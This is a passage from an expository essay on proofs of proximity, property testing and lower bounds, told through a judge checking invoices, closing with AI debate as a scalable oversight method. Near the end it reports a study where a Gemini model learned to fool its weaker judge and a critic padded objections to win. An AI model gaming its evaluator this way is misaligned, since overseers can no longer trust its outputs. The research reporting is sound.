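The two majority ledgers need certificates of the same size but differ in ρ by a factor of about 125,000. With 666,667 lines marked genuine, a false conclusion requires at least 166,667 of them to be lies. A judge who opens one of the marked invoices at random therefore catches a lie with probability at least

166,667 / 666,667, which is slightly more than 1/4.

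The chance that ten checks all miss the lie is at most (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6%, so the judge catches the liar about 94% of the time. Without the ledger, she needed 266 openings to be about as sure.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a recursive debate on this measure and uses published papers as its example. If two thirds of the papers in a field allegedly support a claim, and a majority is enough to establish it, then ρ is 4. If the alleged count is 50 out of 99, a checker has to check all 50, since one bad paper would overturn the result. The judge can compute ρ from the list alone, so she knows how fragile the conclusion is before checking any papers.

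### Why no cleverer checks can do better

Aaronson analyses the problem as a game. The judge names an invoice, a forger picks a set of errors that reverses the conclusion, and the judge wins if her invoice is in the set. If she chooses the invoice at random according to the dual weights, she wins with probability at least 1/ρ, and a forger who chooses the set according to the weights from the first program can prevent her from doing better than 1/ρ.

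The same idea limits a judge who makes m checks and chooses each after seeing the results of the earlier ones. Li and colleagues prove it in a few steps:

1. Start with an archive that matches the ledger. Let aᵢ be the probability that the judge opens invoice i. These probabilities add up to at most m, since she opens at most m invoices.
2. Pick a sensitive block at random, choosing block B with probability w_B/ρ, where the w_B are the best weights in the first program. Each invoice then lands in the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ, because the blocks that contain it have total weight at most 1.
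3. Add up the aᵢ over the chosen block. The average of this sum is at most m/ρ, so at least one block has a sum no larger than that.
4. Change every invoice in that block and leave the ledger alone. The ledger's conclusion is now false. But for the same coin tosses, the judge sees exactly what she saw before unless she opens an invoice in the block, which happens with probability at most m/ρ.

Her probability of accepting can therefore change by at most m/ρ. Talking to the prover doesn't help, because he can keep answering as though the archive had not changed. To err at most 5% of the time in both cases, she needs that probability to change by at least 0.9, which takes at least 0.9ρ openings. The minimum is 900,000 openings for "all genuine" and 450,001 for the bare majority, and no ledger can reduce either number. For the two-thirds majority, the lower bound is only 4 openings, compared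 with the 11 that her sampling plan uses.

### With a ledger and without one

Aaronson asked whether a judge who tolerates error can also do without a helper if the number of openings she makes is the product of the randomised measures for "true" and "false". In *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2013, journal version 2016), Kulkarni and Tal proved one ingredient of such a bound. The dual weights for a true archive and a false one must overlap by a total of at least 1 on the invoices where the archives differ. They tried to turn this into an algorithm like Blum and Impagliazzo's but reported that they could not.

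It is also hard to prove that a judge does badly without a ledger. *All Classical Adversary Methods are Equivalent for Total Functions*, by Ambainis, Kokainis and colleagues, studies a standard family of methods for showing that a judge working alone needs many openings. For claims that have a definite truth value on every possible archive, all the known methods in the family give a bound equal to fractional block sensitivity. They therefore can't show that she needs more than a constant multiple of the openings she would need with a ledger.

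A ledger can save much more when the judge can rule out some possible contents of the archive in advance. Suppose each of a million invoices has a serial number, and she knows that either all the numbers are different or each one appears exactly twice. If the ledger lists a million different numbers but each number really appears twice, at least half the lines are wrong, and five random checks expose the error with probability 97%. Without the ledger, she has to find a matching pair, and she has less than a 5% chance of finding one in 300 random openings. Aaronson also proved that for some claims of this kind, a handful of checks is enough with a ledger, while without one even a quantum computer needs on the order of n/log n queries.

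## From 1996: property testing and proofs of proximity

Even with a ledger, a judge has to open 950,000 of a million invoices to have a 95% chance of catching a single forgery. If she only has to reject archives in which at least 2% of the invoices would have to change to make the claim true, opening 149 invoices gives her the same chance. This holds for any claim she can check from a complete ledger, because a ledger that satisfies the claim must differ from such an archive in at least 2% of its lines.

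But the ledger is still a million lines long, and she has to read all of it. Under the softer standard, every claim needs only a few openings, and the problem is to keep the prover's messages short.

### Testing without a helper

*Property testing* applies the softer standard to a judge who works alone. A *property* is the set of inputs for which a claim is true. An input is ε-far from the property if more than a fraction ε of its entries would have to change to put it in the set. A tester must accept each input in the set, and reject each ε-far input, with probability at least 2/3. According to *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity*, the field began with papers by Rubinfeld and Sudan in 1996 and by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron in 1998.

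Suppose every invoice carries a number, and the claim is that no two invoices have the same one. Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum, in *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, describe the obvious tester: open some random invoices, and reject if a number turns up twice. It never rejects a true claim. If at least 2% of a million invoices would need a new number, it works as follows:

1. A group of s invoices with the same number needs s − 1 new numbers, and it contains at least (s − 1)/2 pairs that don't overlap. Since the archive needs at least 20,000 new numbers, it contains at least 10,000 such pairs.
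2. The judge opens each invoice with probability 1.74%, which comes to about 17,400 openings. She opens both invoices of a given pair with probability 0.0174², or about 0.0003.
3. The chance that she misses all 10,000 pairs is at most (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, which is just under 5%.

In general, this tester needs on the order of √(n/ε) openings. Any tester needs at least on the order of √n, because a judge who opens fewer will probably see no repeated numbers, whether or not the claim is true.

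### Adding a prover

In the proof systems of the early 1990s, the judge could read the whole input without it counting toward the query limit. In *Fast approximate PCPs*, first presented in 1999, Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld asked how a prover could help a judge who has no time to read the whole input. One of their examples is a company that wants to show advertisers how many machines have visited its website. The company can supply a list, but it may have padded it with duplicates.

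Their check for duplicates uses very few openings. The judge opens a random invoice, tells the prover its number but not where she found it, and asks him where it is. If all the numbers are different, an honest prover always answers correctly. If s invoices share the number, he has to guess which one she opened, and he is wrong with probability (s − 1)/s. Averaged over all the invoices, his chance of being wrong is at least the fraction of invoices that need new numbers. If that fraction is 2%, the judge catches him with probability 95% by asking 149 questions, whereas she would need 17,400 openings without his help. The check depends on keeping her choice secret, as it did when she shuffled one of two networks and asked the prover which it was. Her work no longer depends on the size of the archive, but the honest prover needs an index of every invoice in it.

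In a *PCP of proximity*, the prover writes one long proof, and the judge counts every bit she reads from the proof or the input. She must accept a true claim with a correct proof and reject an input that is far from satisfying the claim, no matter what the proof contains. Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues introduced these proofs in *Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding* (2005), and Dinur and Reingold independently found a closely related notion.

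Both pairs of ideas came out of an effort to check ordinary PCPs in two stages. First, the judge works out which bits of the proof she would read and what test she would apply to them. Then, instead of reading them all, she asks for a second, much smaller proof that those bits pass the test, and compares it with a few of them. This check only detects a failure if the bits are far from any that would pass, so the first proof has to be *robust*, meaning that if the claim is false, the bits she would have read are usually that far from passing. By repeating this step, Ben-Sasson and colleagues built proofs that a judge can check by reading a constant number of bits. For a circuit of size n, the proofs have length n times exp((log n)^ε), for any positive constant ε.

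A judge with such a proof inspects few facts and reads few message bits, but the proof is typically longer than the input, and the prover has to write all of it.

### Interactive proofs of proximity

If the judge reads everything the prover sends, the messages have to be short. *Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) works out what she can verify in that case. *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)* (Goldreich, 2026) defines an interactive proof of proximity by the same two conditions as a tester, except that an honest prover helps the judge accept inputs in the set, and she must reject ε-far inputs whatever the prover does.

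The quantities to keep small are the judge's queries, the *communication* (the total length of the prover's messages), the *rounds* (the number of messages the prover sends) and the honest prover's work. A plain ledger takes one round, about 1/ε queries and n bits of communication, so an interactive proof of proximity is only interesting if its queries and communication are both well below n.

Rothblum and colleagues gave a proof of proximity for the claim that the dots of a network fall into two groups, with every line running from one group to the other. The judge takes a random walk along the lines and keeps the number of steps secret. She tells the prover where she started and ended, and asks whether the number of steps was odd or even. If the claim is true, the prover can work out the answer from the endpoints. If the network is far from having two such groups, and short random walks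 mix well enough to end almost anywhere, the endpoints give him too little information and he sometimes guesses wrong. The judge needs on the order of log n/ε queries, compared with on the order of √n without a prover.

### Following a count down to one invoice

For a count, the prover can commit himself in stages. Suppose he claims that 666,667 of the million invoices are genuine, when the true number is 646,667. Amir and colleagues describe a protocol that, with blocks of ten, runs like this:

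1. The prover divides the archive into ten blocks of 100,000 invoices and says how many in each are genuine. The judge checks that the ten numbers add up to 666,667.
2. She picks one block at random. He divides it into ten blocks of 10,000 and splits its number among them, and she checks the sum again.
3. They continue until, after six splits, she reaches a single invoice that he has marked as genuine or forged. She opens it, and rejects if the mark is wrong.

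His claim is 20,000 too high, so his ten numbers in the first step are too high by 20,000 in total. He overstates the average block of 100,000 by 2,000, which is still 2% of its size. The same is true at every later step, so at the end he has overstated the average invoice by 0.02. He can overstate a single invoice only by marking a forgery as genuine, which overstates it by 1, so the judge finds such a mark with probability at least 0.02.

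He can't improve his chances by moving the errors around. If he puts them all in two blocks of 10,000 by claiming that every invoice there is genuine when none is, the judge reaches those blocks only 2% of the time, but she always catches him when she does.

If the claimed share is wrong by g, each path reveals the error with probability at least g, so about 1/g paths are enough. A judge who samples without the prover's help needs about 1/g² openings, because she has to estimate a proportion. With the prover's marks, she checks a specific prediction at each opening, and one wrong prediction proves that he lied. The table shows what each method requires for a 5% chance of error in an archive of a million. The first split is the same for every path, so the prover sends it only once.

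| Error in the share (g) | Openings without a prover | Openings with a prover | Message bits, six splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 149 | 53,810 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 299 | 107,810 |
| 0.001 | all 1,000,000 | 2,995 | 1,078,370 |

In the last row, the messages are longer than a ledger with one bit per invoice, so the prover would communicate less by sending the ledger.

An honest prover who knows the exact counts always passes. In *Hamming Weight Proofs of Proximity with One-Sided Error*, Arnon, Ben-David and Yogev (2024) illustrate why this matters with the 2022 dispute over Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, in which the share of spambots among users became an issue. If Twitter had published a proof that sometimes fails even when the claim is true, Musk could have searched for coin tosses that made it fail and accused the company of lying.

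Without a prover, a judge who never rejects a true claim may have to open more than a third of the archive. Suppose the claim is that at least two thirds of the invoices are genuine. She must sometimes reject an archive that contains only forgeries. If we keep the coin tosses that led her to reject it and replace every invoice she didn't open with a genuine one, she sees the same forgeries and rejects again. If she opened no more than a third of the archive, she has now rejected a true claim. Arnon and colleagues also give a two-round proof that never fails for a true claim. For a fixed g and a fixed chance of error, the judge opens a single invoice and reads on the order of log n bits of the prover's messages.

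### Every claim that a shallow circuit can decide

The count works because a total splits into smaller totals. The main theorem of 2013 covers a much larger range of claims, namely every property that a certain kind of shallow circuit can decide. A *circuit* is a network of simple gates, each of which combines two bits, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from the input to the answer. A circuit is shallow if its depth is at most a fixed power of log n. The number of gates must also be polynomial, and a computer with very little memory must be able to write out the design. Rothblum and colleagues proved that all these properties have interactive proofs of proximity with roughly √n queries, roughly √n bits of communication, and a number of rounds that is a power of log n.

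In one of Goldreich's examples, the claim is that a list of about a million values in a finite field, one for each element of the field, comes from a polynomial of degree 500,000. Without a prover, the judge has to inspect at least 500,002 values, since any 500,001 values fit some polynomial of that degree. By the theorem, roughly √n queries are enough when the judge has a prover.

Goldreich states the theorem with an adjustable number η, which can be anything up to ε:

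queries ≈ 1/η and communication ≈ η × n.

The product is about n, whatever η is. For an archive of a trillion invoices, the judge could open a million and read about a million bits, or open 10,000 and read about 100 million bits. These figures leave out powers of the circuit's depth and factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. The 2013 paper set η equal to ε, which, as Goldreich points out, made it look as if a stricter judge had less to read.

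The proof has two stages. The first uses a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum that goes through the circuit from the answer back to the input. It encodes the values in each layer of gates as a polynomial, and repeatedly turns a claim about one value of a layer's polynomial into a claim about one value of the polynomial for the layer below. The judge ends up with a claim that the archive's polynomial has the value v at a random point. As with the sum-check protocol, she would have to open every invoice to compute that value.

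She wants to conclude that if the original claim is false, the archive is far from any archive with the value v at that point. One point is not enough, because so many archives are close to hers that some will have the right value by chance, even if they all violate the original claim. For a million invoices and η = 0.001, there are fewer than 2^11,408 archives within that distance. In each run of the protocol, a given archive that violates the claim has the right value with probability at most 1/2. She can do 11,413 runs in parallel without opening an invoice, and the chance that any of these archives has the right values at all 11,413 points is then at most 1/32. So if the original claim is false, her archive is probably more than 0.1% away from every archive that fits all the values.

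The second stage checks whether the archive fits those values. In the simplest version, the invoices form a square grid with √n rows and √n columns, and the polynomial extends the grid in both directions:

1. For each point from the first stage, the prover sends the polynomial's values in that point's column for all √n original rows. The judge checks that they are consistent with the claimed value at the point.
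2. She now has a separate claim about each row, namely that its extension has certain values in certain columns. If the archive as a whole is far from fitting, the rows are on average just as far from fitting their own claims.
3. She picks some rows at random, multiplies each by a random number and adds them together. The prover sends the resulting row. She checks that it fits the combined claims, then compares it with the archive in a few random columns. For each comparison she opens one invoice in every row she picked.

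The judge doesn't know whether the errors are concentrated in one row or spread thinly over all of them. She therefore picks the number of rows to combine at random from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and repeats the process often enough to guess well. With the best choice of η, this version needs about n^(3/4) queries and n^(3/4) bits. Rothblum and colleagues reduce both to about √n by using a grid with more dimensions. Most of the time, the prover and judge apply the same steps again to the combined row instead of having the prover send it.

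The theorem is about very large inputs. With a million invoices, the 11,413 runs would take more than a million bits even at 88 bits each, so a plain ledger would be shorter.

### Reducing the overhead

The factors the formula omits come mostly from the second stage. In the 2013 protocol they amount to roughly 2^(log n / log log n). Rothblum and Rothblum (2026), in *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead*, reduce them to a power of log n.

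They cut the archive into two halves and add a random multiple of the second half to the first. The combined list is half as long, but the judge has to open two invoices to learn one of its entries. To offset the extra opening, the combined list must be twice as far from fitting the claimed values as the archive was. The distance doubles if the errors in the two halves fall in different places, but doesn't grow if they fall in the same places. The judge therefore rearranges the second half at random before adding it, so that few errors coincide. She and the prover repeat this until the list is short enough for the prover to send.

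Goyal, Hong and Kalai found an error in the original version, from 2020. The rearrangement could raise the degree of a polynomial that had degree one in each variable, and the next step then failed. The 2026 version uses a simpler rearrangement that keeps the degree the same. Under a reasonable cryptographic assumption, no protocol that handles all these claims can bring the product of queries and communication much below n.

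The improvement also helps judges who read the whole input. Rothblum and Rothblum use it to let a prover show that k statements are all true, provided each has exactly one valid written proof. The length of the messages grows only as a power of log k. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) likewise uses proofs of proximity as an intermediate step toward a result about ordinary interactive proofs.

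### When some facts matter more than others

So far, every invoice has counted equally. If a forger replaces 1,000 invoices in a million, a judge with a 2% tolerance will probably miss the change because it affects only 0.1% of the archive, even though those invoices may account for a fifth of the money.

*Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* measures distance by arbitrary weights that the judge doesn't know. She can open any invoice she likes, and she can draw invoices at random with probabilities given by the weights, for example by following randomly chosen payments. For every property that a shallow circuit can decide, and any number τ up to √n, the paper gives a protocol with τ + O(1/ε) random draws, the same number of chosen openings, and about n/τ + 1/ε bits of communication, up to powers of log n. When ε is at least τ/n, this matches the best general protocols for equal weights,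 but for smaller ε the judge has to read more.

### A prover who also reads little

In almost all these protocols, the honest prover has to inspect the entire input. That is a problem when inspection takes a lot of work for him too, as in evaluating AI models, to which Couteau and colleagues apply proofs of proximity. Amir and colleagues therefore look for protocols in which the judge opens fewer invoices than she would need to open alone, and the honest prover opens not many more than she would need alone.

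For a count, the prover can estimate the number in each block by sampling. His estimates will not add up exactly, so the judge must tolerate small discrepancies. With r rounds, Amir and colleagues allow a discrepancy of g/(3r) of the block at each split. A liar can use this allowance to hide part of his error, but an error of at least g/2 remains after all the rounds. The judge again needs only on the order of 1/g openings. If the number of rounds grows with log n, the number of openings the honest prover needs grows as 1/g³ times a power of log n.

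This is useful only for enormous archives. With g = 0.02 and six rounds, the judge has to estimate each block's share to within about 0.06 percentage points, and a single estimate that precise takes more than 1.6 million openings.

A more practical example is the claim that all the invoices have different numbers. Amir and colleagues at first conjectured that either the judge or the prover would have to open many invoices, but then found a protocol in which neither does. The judge sends the prover a random list of invoices, and he reports their numbers. She rejects if any number appears twice, and otherwise opens some of the listed invoices to check his report. Suppose again that 20,000 of a million invoices need new numbers, and she sends him a random fifth of the archive. The list will contain both invoices from about 400 of the 10,000 matching pairs, so he has to lie about at least 400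 of the 200,000 invoices. If she checks 1,600 of them, she catches him with probability 95%.

| Who helps | Judge's openings | Honest prover's openings |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 17,400 | none |
| A prover who reads a fifth of the archive | 1,600 | 200,000 |
| A prover who reads everything | 149 | 1,000,000 |

They also cover claims that a machine can check by reading the archive once, in a fixed order, with constant memory, such as the claim that no two neighbouring invoices are both forged. For these claims too, the judge needs only on the order of 1/ε openings.

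A prover who reads few facts can only help with claims that the judge could have tested by herself. She could play both parts, reading the facts the honest prover would read as well as her own, and reach the same verdict. Together, the prover and judge must therefore read at least as many facts as a tester working alone needs.

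## From 2013: claims that no proof of proximity makes cheap

A prover who has read the whole archive may not save the judge much work, because she may have to read a lot from him. How much she must read depends on the claim, the number of messages they exchange, and whether she can choose what to inspect.

### More claims than judges

There are far more claims about an archive than ways for a judge to check one with little effort. Gur and Rothblum used this fact to prove a lower bound for proofs made of a single written message, and Wood (2026), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, extends the counting argument to conversations. Suppose a claim is true of exactly 2^(n/2) of the 2ⁿ possible archives, and the judge must reject any archive in which more than 10% of the invoices would have to change for the claim to be true.

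1. A branching tree can represent everything the judge might do. At each node she tosses a coin, opens an invoice, or sends or receives one bit. If she takes at most d steps, the tree has fewer than 2^(d+1) nodes, each with about n possible labels, so there are at most about n^(2^(d+1)) different trees.
2. The tree determines which archives a prover can get her to accept. If she checks the claim correctly, all of them are within 10% of an archive for which it is true. Fewer than 2^(0.47n) archives lie within 10% of any given one, so she accepts fewer than 2^(0.97n) in total.
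3. Now choose the claim at random, by picking 2^(n/2) archives for which it will be true. Each of them is among those a given tree accepts with probability at most 2^(−0.03n). The chance that the tree accepts them all is therefore at most 2^(−0.03n × 2^(n/2)).
4. The number of trees can only make up for such a small probability if d is at least about n/2.

The judge never needs many more coin tosses than message bits. For almost every claim of this kind, her openings and message bits must therefore add up to at least about n/4, which is 250,000 when n is a million. The obvious proof needs about twice that. The prover uses 500,000 bits to say which of the 2^(n/2) archives this one is, and the judge checks his answer with 29 openings.

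Wood proves a similar bound for judges with quantum computers, who can inspect many invoices in superposition and exchange quantum states with the prover. Such a judge has a continuum of strategies, so Wood rounds each one to a nearby member of a finite set, without changing its verdicts much, and counts the members of that set. In the example above, the total is still at least 0.04n when n is large, no matter how many messages the judge and prover exchange or how long the judge computes.

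The bound is sharper for a single written message. *Verifiable Outsourcing of Computation* (Rothblum, 2015) considers random claims that are true of 2ᵗ archives, with t below n/10. With a proof of p bits, the judge almost always needs at least t − p − O(log n) openings, so each bit of proof reduces the number of openings by at most about one. If n is a million and t is 90,000, she still needs nearly 80,000 openings with a proof of 10,000 bits. The number falls to a few dozen only when the proof is long enough to identify the whole archive.

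These bounds need no unproved assumptions, but they apply to random claims, which nobody would make. A random claim follows no rule, so stating it would mean listing every archive for which it is true. Rothblum left open the problem of finding an explicit claim that is as hard to prove with a single written message. The known bounds are weaker for claims that someone could state.

### One written message

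A *non-interactive proof of proximity* is a single message that the judge reads in full before she opens any invoices. The prover can write it once, attach it to the archive, and let any number of judges use it.

A very short message can't help much, because a judge without a prover could try all 2ᵖ possible messages of p bits herself and accept if any of them convinced her. She would have to repeat each check about p times to keep the errors from adding up, so a p-bit message reduces the number of openings by a factor of at most about p × 2ᵖ.

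But Gur and Rothblum found claims for which a message of about log n bits reduces the number of openings from n^0.999 to a constant. Suppose the archive consists of two lists, each written in an error-correcting code that lets the judge recover any entry with a few queries, and the claim is that some entry is marked in both lists. The prover only has to name that entry, and the judge can then check it in both lists.

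The judge has to use the message to decide which invoices to open. If she chose them without it, she could open them once and check every possible message against the same invoices. Rothblum shows that she could then do without a prover by opening about p × q invoices, where q is the number she needs to open with one.

Dall'Agnol, Gur and Lachish (2020), in *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms*, used this to show that the gap Gur and Rothblum found is about as large as it can be. They proved that a judge who makes q queries can get by with a random sample of

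n^(1 − 1/O(q² log² q))

entries, provided that small changes to an input she should reject don't alter her verdict. In the easiest case, she picks one of 333,333 non-overlapping groups of three invoices at random and opens it. A random tenth of the archive contains any given group with probability 1/1,000, so it contains about 333 complete groups, and she can judge from those. The hard part of the proof deals with groups that overlap. Since the sample doesn't depend on the prover's message, she can try every message on it. So whenever a short message and a constant number of queries are enough to verify a claim, a judge with no prover can test it without reading the whole input.

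A single written message can also require exponentially more queries and bits than a conversation. Take a table of √n rows and √n columns whose entries come from a low-degree polynomial, and the claim that the entries in a certain square block add up to zero. In a single message, the prover can send a polynomial that gives the sum for each row. The judge checks that the sums for the block's rows add up to zero, then adds up a random row herself to check the polynomial. She reads about √n numbers from him and about √n from the table. In a conversation, she could name the row and make him defend its sum, as in the sum-check protocol. With more dimensions, the conversation needs only a power of log n queries and bits, while for a single message the total stays close to √n. This bound needs no unproved assumptions either. A much smaller total would give two people, each holding a list, an impossibly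 short written proof that their lists have nothing in common.

### A few exchanges

Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson proved a lower bound for short conversations in 2013. In Goldreich's presentation, the judge tosses all her coins and shows them to the prover, he replies with p bits, and she opens q invoices. For any given coin tosses, she accepts if at least one of 2^(p+q) combinations of reply and invoice contents satisfies her. Each combination involves at most q invoices, so her verdict is a simple formula, an "or" of many short "ands".

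A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that looks random. One known generator needs a seed of only about (p + q)² log n bits to produce n bits that no formula of this kind and size can distinguish from random ones. Suppose the claim is that the archive is one of the generator's outputs. The judge must accept every output and reject almost all random archives, because hardly any of them are close to an output. She can't do both unless the seed is at least about n/2 bits long, so p + q must be at least on the order of √(n/log n).

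This result is also unconditional, but it weakens quickly as the conversation gets longer. With r rounds, in which the judge sends only coin tosses and can toss more after the last reply, the bound becomes

pʳ × q ≥ constant × √(n/log n).

If we ignore the constant, 398 bits and 398 openings satisfy the bound for one round on an archive of a trillion invoices, and 55 of each satisfy it for two rounds.

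Wood proves an unconditional bound, for any number of rounds, on verifying a claim based on Forrelation, a measure of how closely one list matches the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer can test this claim without a prover, using a constant number of queries. An ordinary judge with a prover needs a total that grows as some power of n, though Wood's theorem does not specify the power.

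### Hiding one fake among many seeds

Kalai and Rothblum found a stronger bound that holds for any number of rounds, but it relies on a cryptographic assumption. They assume that some generator turns seeds of τ bits into outputs of 2τ bits that no computation can distinguish from random strings unless it takes on the order of 2^τ steps or more, up to a constant factor in the exponent. They also assume that the judge computes in polynomial time. As Rothblum states the result, for every number of queries q there is then an easily computed claim for which

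q × c ≥ constant × n,

where c is the number of bits exchanged. The claim depends on q. With q = √n, the result gives a claim for which queries and message bits add up to at least on the order of √n. If a shallow circuit can compute the generator, one can decide the claim too, and the protocol by Rothblum and Rothblum then comes within a power of log n of the bound.

For this claim, the archive contains 4q strings, written together in an error-correcting code, followed by 4q seeds. The claim is that the generator produces each string from the corresponding seed. If a judge could verify this by exchanging far fewer than τ bits with a prover, someone could use her to break the generator:

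1. Take a string that may or may not be an output. Put it in a random position among 4q − 1 real outputs with known seeds, and fill its own seed slot with random bits.
2. If the string is an output, let the honest prover argue as though its true seed were in the slot. Nothing he says reveals which slot is fake, so a judge who makes q queries misses it with probability at least 3/4 and usually accepts.
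3. If the string is not an output, no seeds can make the claim true. The code ensures that the archive is far from any for which it is true, so the judge usually rejects, whatever the prover says.
4. A computer can try out all the replies in a conversation of c bits in roughly 2ᶜ steps. It could therefore recognise the generator's outputs much faster than the assumption allows.

The bound assumes that a liar has unlimited computing power. Rothblum points out that if the liar's power is limited, four messages are enough to avoid the bound. The prover writes a PCP of proximity, commits to it with a short cryptographic fingerprint, and reveals only the bits the judge asks for. Quantum judges can also do better than √n. Wood gives a quantum protocol with a total of about n^(2/5) for every claim that a shallow circuit can decide, and shows under a similar assumption that the total can't be much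 less than n^(1/3) for some of these claims.

### When the judge can only sample

In all these results, the judge can choose which invoice to open. If she can only watch random items arrive, a proof may require far more work from the honest prover.

Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, study claims about the frequencies of N possible items. One such claim is that all the items that occur are equally common. A judge working alone needs on the order of N^(2/3) samples to test it. With a prover who draws somewhat more than N samples, she needs only about √N. For a million possible items, that reduces her samples from about 10,000 to about 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Herman and Rothblum prove that either the judge draws on the order of N^(2/3) samples, as she would alone, or the honest prover draws on the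 order of N.

They prove it by showing that a judge could invent the samples of a prover who draws too few. Suppose she knows that half of the N items occur if the claim is true. She mixes the unknown data half and half with her own data, spread evenly over a block of new items, and shuffles all the names. If the claim is true of the unknown data, it is also true of the mixture, and a sample taken only from her block looks like an honest prover's as long as it is small enough to fit there. If the claim is far from true, a sound protocol has to reject it whatever sample the prover sends, including one she invented. She can therefore run the protocol without a prover, so she must draw at least as many samples in it as she would need to test the claim alone.

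The argument holds however many messages the prover and verifier exchange, and it also covers protocols that are secure only against dishonest provers with limited computing power. Herman and Rothblum prove similar results for the chance that several random draws are all the same item and, with a slightly weaker conclusion, for the number of different items.

This result does not always hold. In *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions*, Goldreich and Rothblum (2025) give properties for which the judge needs fewer samples than testing requires, and the honest prover needs fewer than learning the whole distribution requires. Amir and colleagues also give proofs for a few kinds of claim when the prover and the judge can choose which invoices to open. In these proofs, the honest prover opens not many more invoices than testing requires.

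### What a second debater changes

An opponent can get around many of these bounds, because disproving a claim may require the judge to inspect much less than proving it would. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A judge needs on the order of √k samples to verify that k items are all equally common, however much the prover knows, but only a constant number to verify that they are far from equally common.

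Suppose a judge wants to know whether all the items on a list are equally common or half of them never occur. She secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to show the prover a real sample or an item picked from the whole list with equal probability, then asks him which it was. A prover who knows the frequencies can be right 75% of the time if half the items never occur, but only half the time if they are all equally common. A few dozen questions are enough to distinguish the two cases.

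Canonne and colleagues' result applies directly to debate, which they do not discuss. Suppose one debater says that the items are equally common and the other says that half are missing. The judge questions only the second debater, and rules for the first if the second fails to convince her. She then needs a few dozen samples even for a million items, whereas with a single prover arguing for equal frequencies she would need on the order of 1,000. Adding provers on the same side would not help, since Canonne and colleagues show that the √k bound still holds when several provers know the same distribution.

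An opponent also defeats the trick with the fake seed. The trick works because nobody tells the judge which slot to open, and an opponent who has read the archive would tell her. If the error is in a long calculation, the opponent can keep choosing the half that contains it until one step is left.

The counting argument still holds, however, because it depends on the number of possible judges, not on the provers. If the judge reads everything the debaters write, her tree still determines which archives she accepts when both sides play as well as they can. There are no more trees than before, so almost every claim still requires a number of openings and message bits proportional to n. In a debate with a fixed number of turns, the judge's verdict can be written as a circuit of fixed depth, and Håstad proved in the 1980s that such circuits must be enormous to determine whether a count is odd.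 To verify the odd-count claim in such a debate, the judge therefore needs a total number of openings and message bits that grows as a power of n.

A protocol that worked even when both debaters lied together would also work with a single prover who wrote both sides, so every single-prover lower bound would apply to it. Questioning the debaters separately may not prevent this, because Kalai and Rothblum's bound also holds for several provers whose answers are correlated, even if no group of them can learn anything about the questions the others received.

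Lower bounds on queries also matter when an honest opponent can't find the lie. The judge and the opponent are in effect one judge checking a dishonest prover, so a lower bound applies to their combined queries. An opponent who has read the whole archive easily meets the bound, and the judge then needs to inspect very little. But if one invoice in a million is forged and the opponent has time to open only 100,000 at random, he has a 10% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, he and the judge must open 950,000 invoices between them.

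## 2018: two competing debaters and a judge who checks one step

A debater who has read the whole archive can show the judge exactly where an opponent lied. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using such debates to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge alone.

In the game, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. That system wins and the other loses.

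In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge never hears most of the arguments about either place. All the possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. A debate can be this short because a debater only has to refute one of the opponent's claims, even if the opponent has made ten.

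Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim is true, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learns to win will learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it is true in a given setting, and they report a small experiment with images.

The system learns by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, users need only its opening answer, because it has learned to give answers it can defend. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model this way on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When it also played a critic that attacked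 its solutions, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near the peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But the critic could fool the judge too. In early runs its objections grew longer and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words.

### Halving the archive

Irving and colleagues show how a debate can settle an exact count, with the number of primes below some limit as their example. The same method works for invoices. Suppose 666,667 of the million invoices are genuine, and Alice claims that 666,668 are.

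1. Alice says how many invoices are genuine in the first half of the archive and how many in the second. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to her total.
2. Bob names a half for which her number is false.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single invoice is left. The judge opens it.

| Round | Invoices in dispute | Alice's total | True total | Alice's two numbers | True numbers | Bob names |
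|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 666,668 | 666,667 | 333,412 + 333,256 | 333,412 + 333,255 | the second half |
| 2 | 500,001 to 1,000,000 | 333,256 | 333,255 | 166,602 + 166,654 | 166,601 + 166,654 | the first half |
| 3 | 500,001 to 750,000 | 166,602 | 166,601 | 83,290 + 83,312 | 83,290 + 83,311 | the second half |
| ... | | | | | | |
| 20 | two invoices | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | the second invoice |

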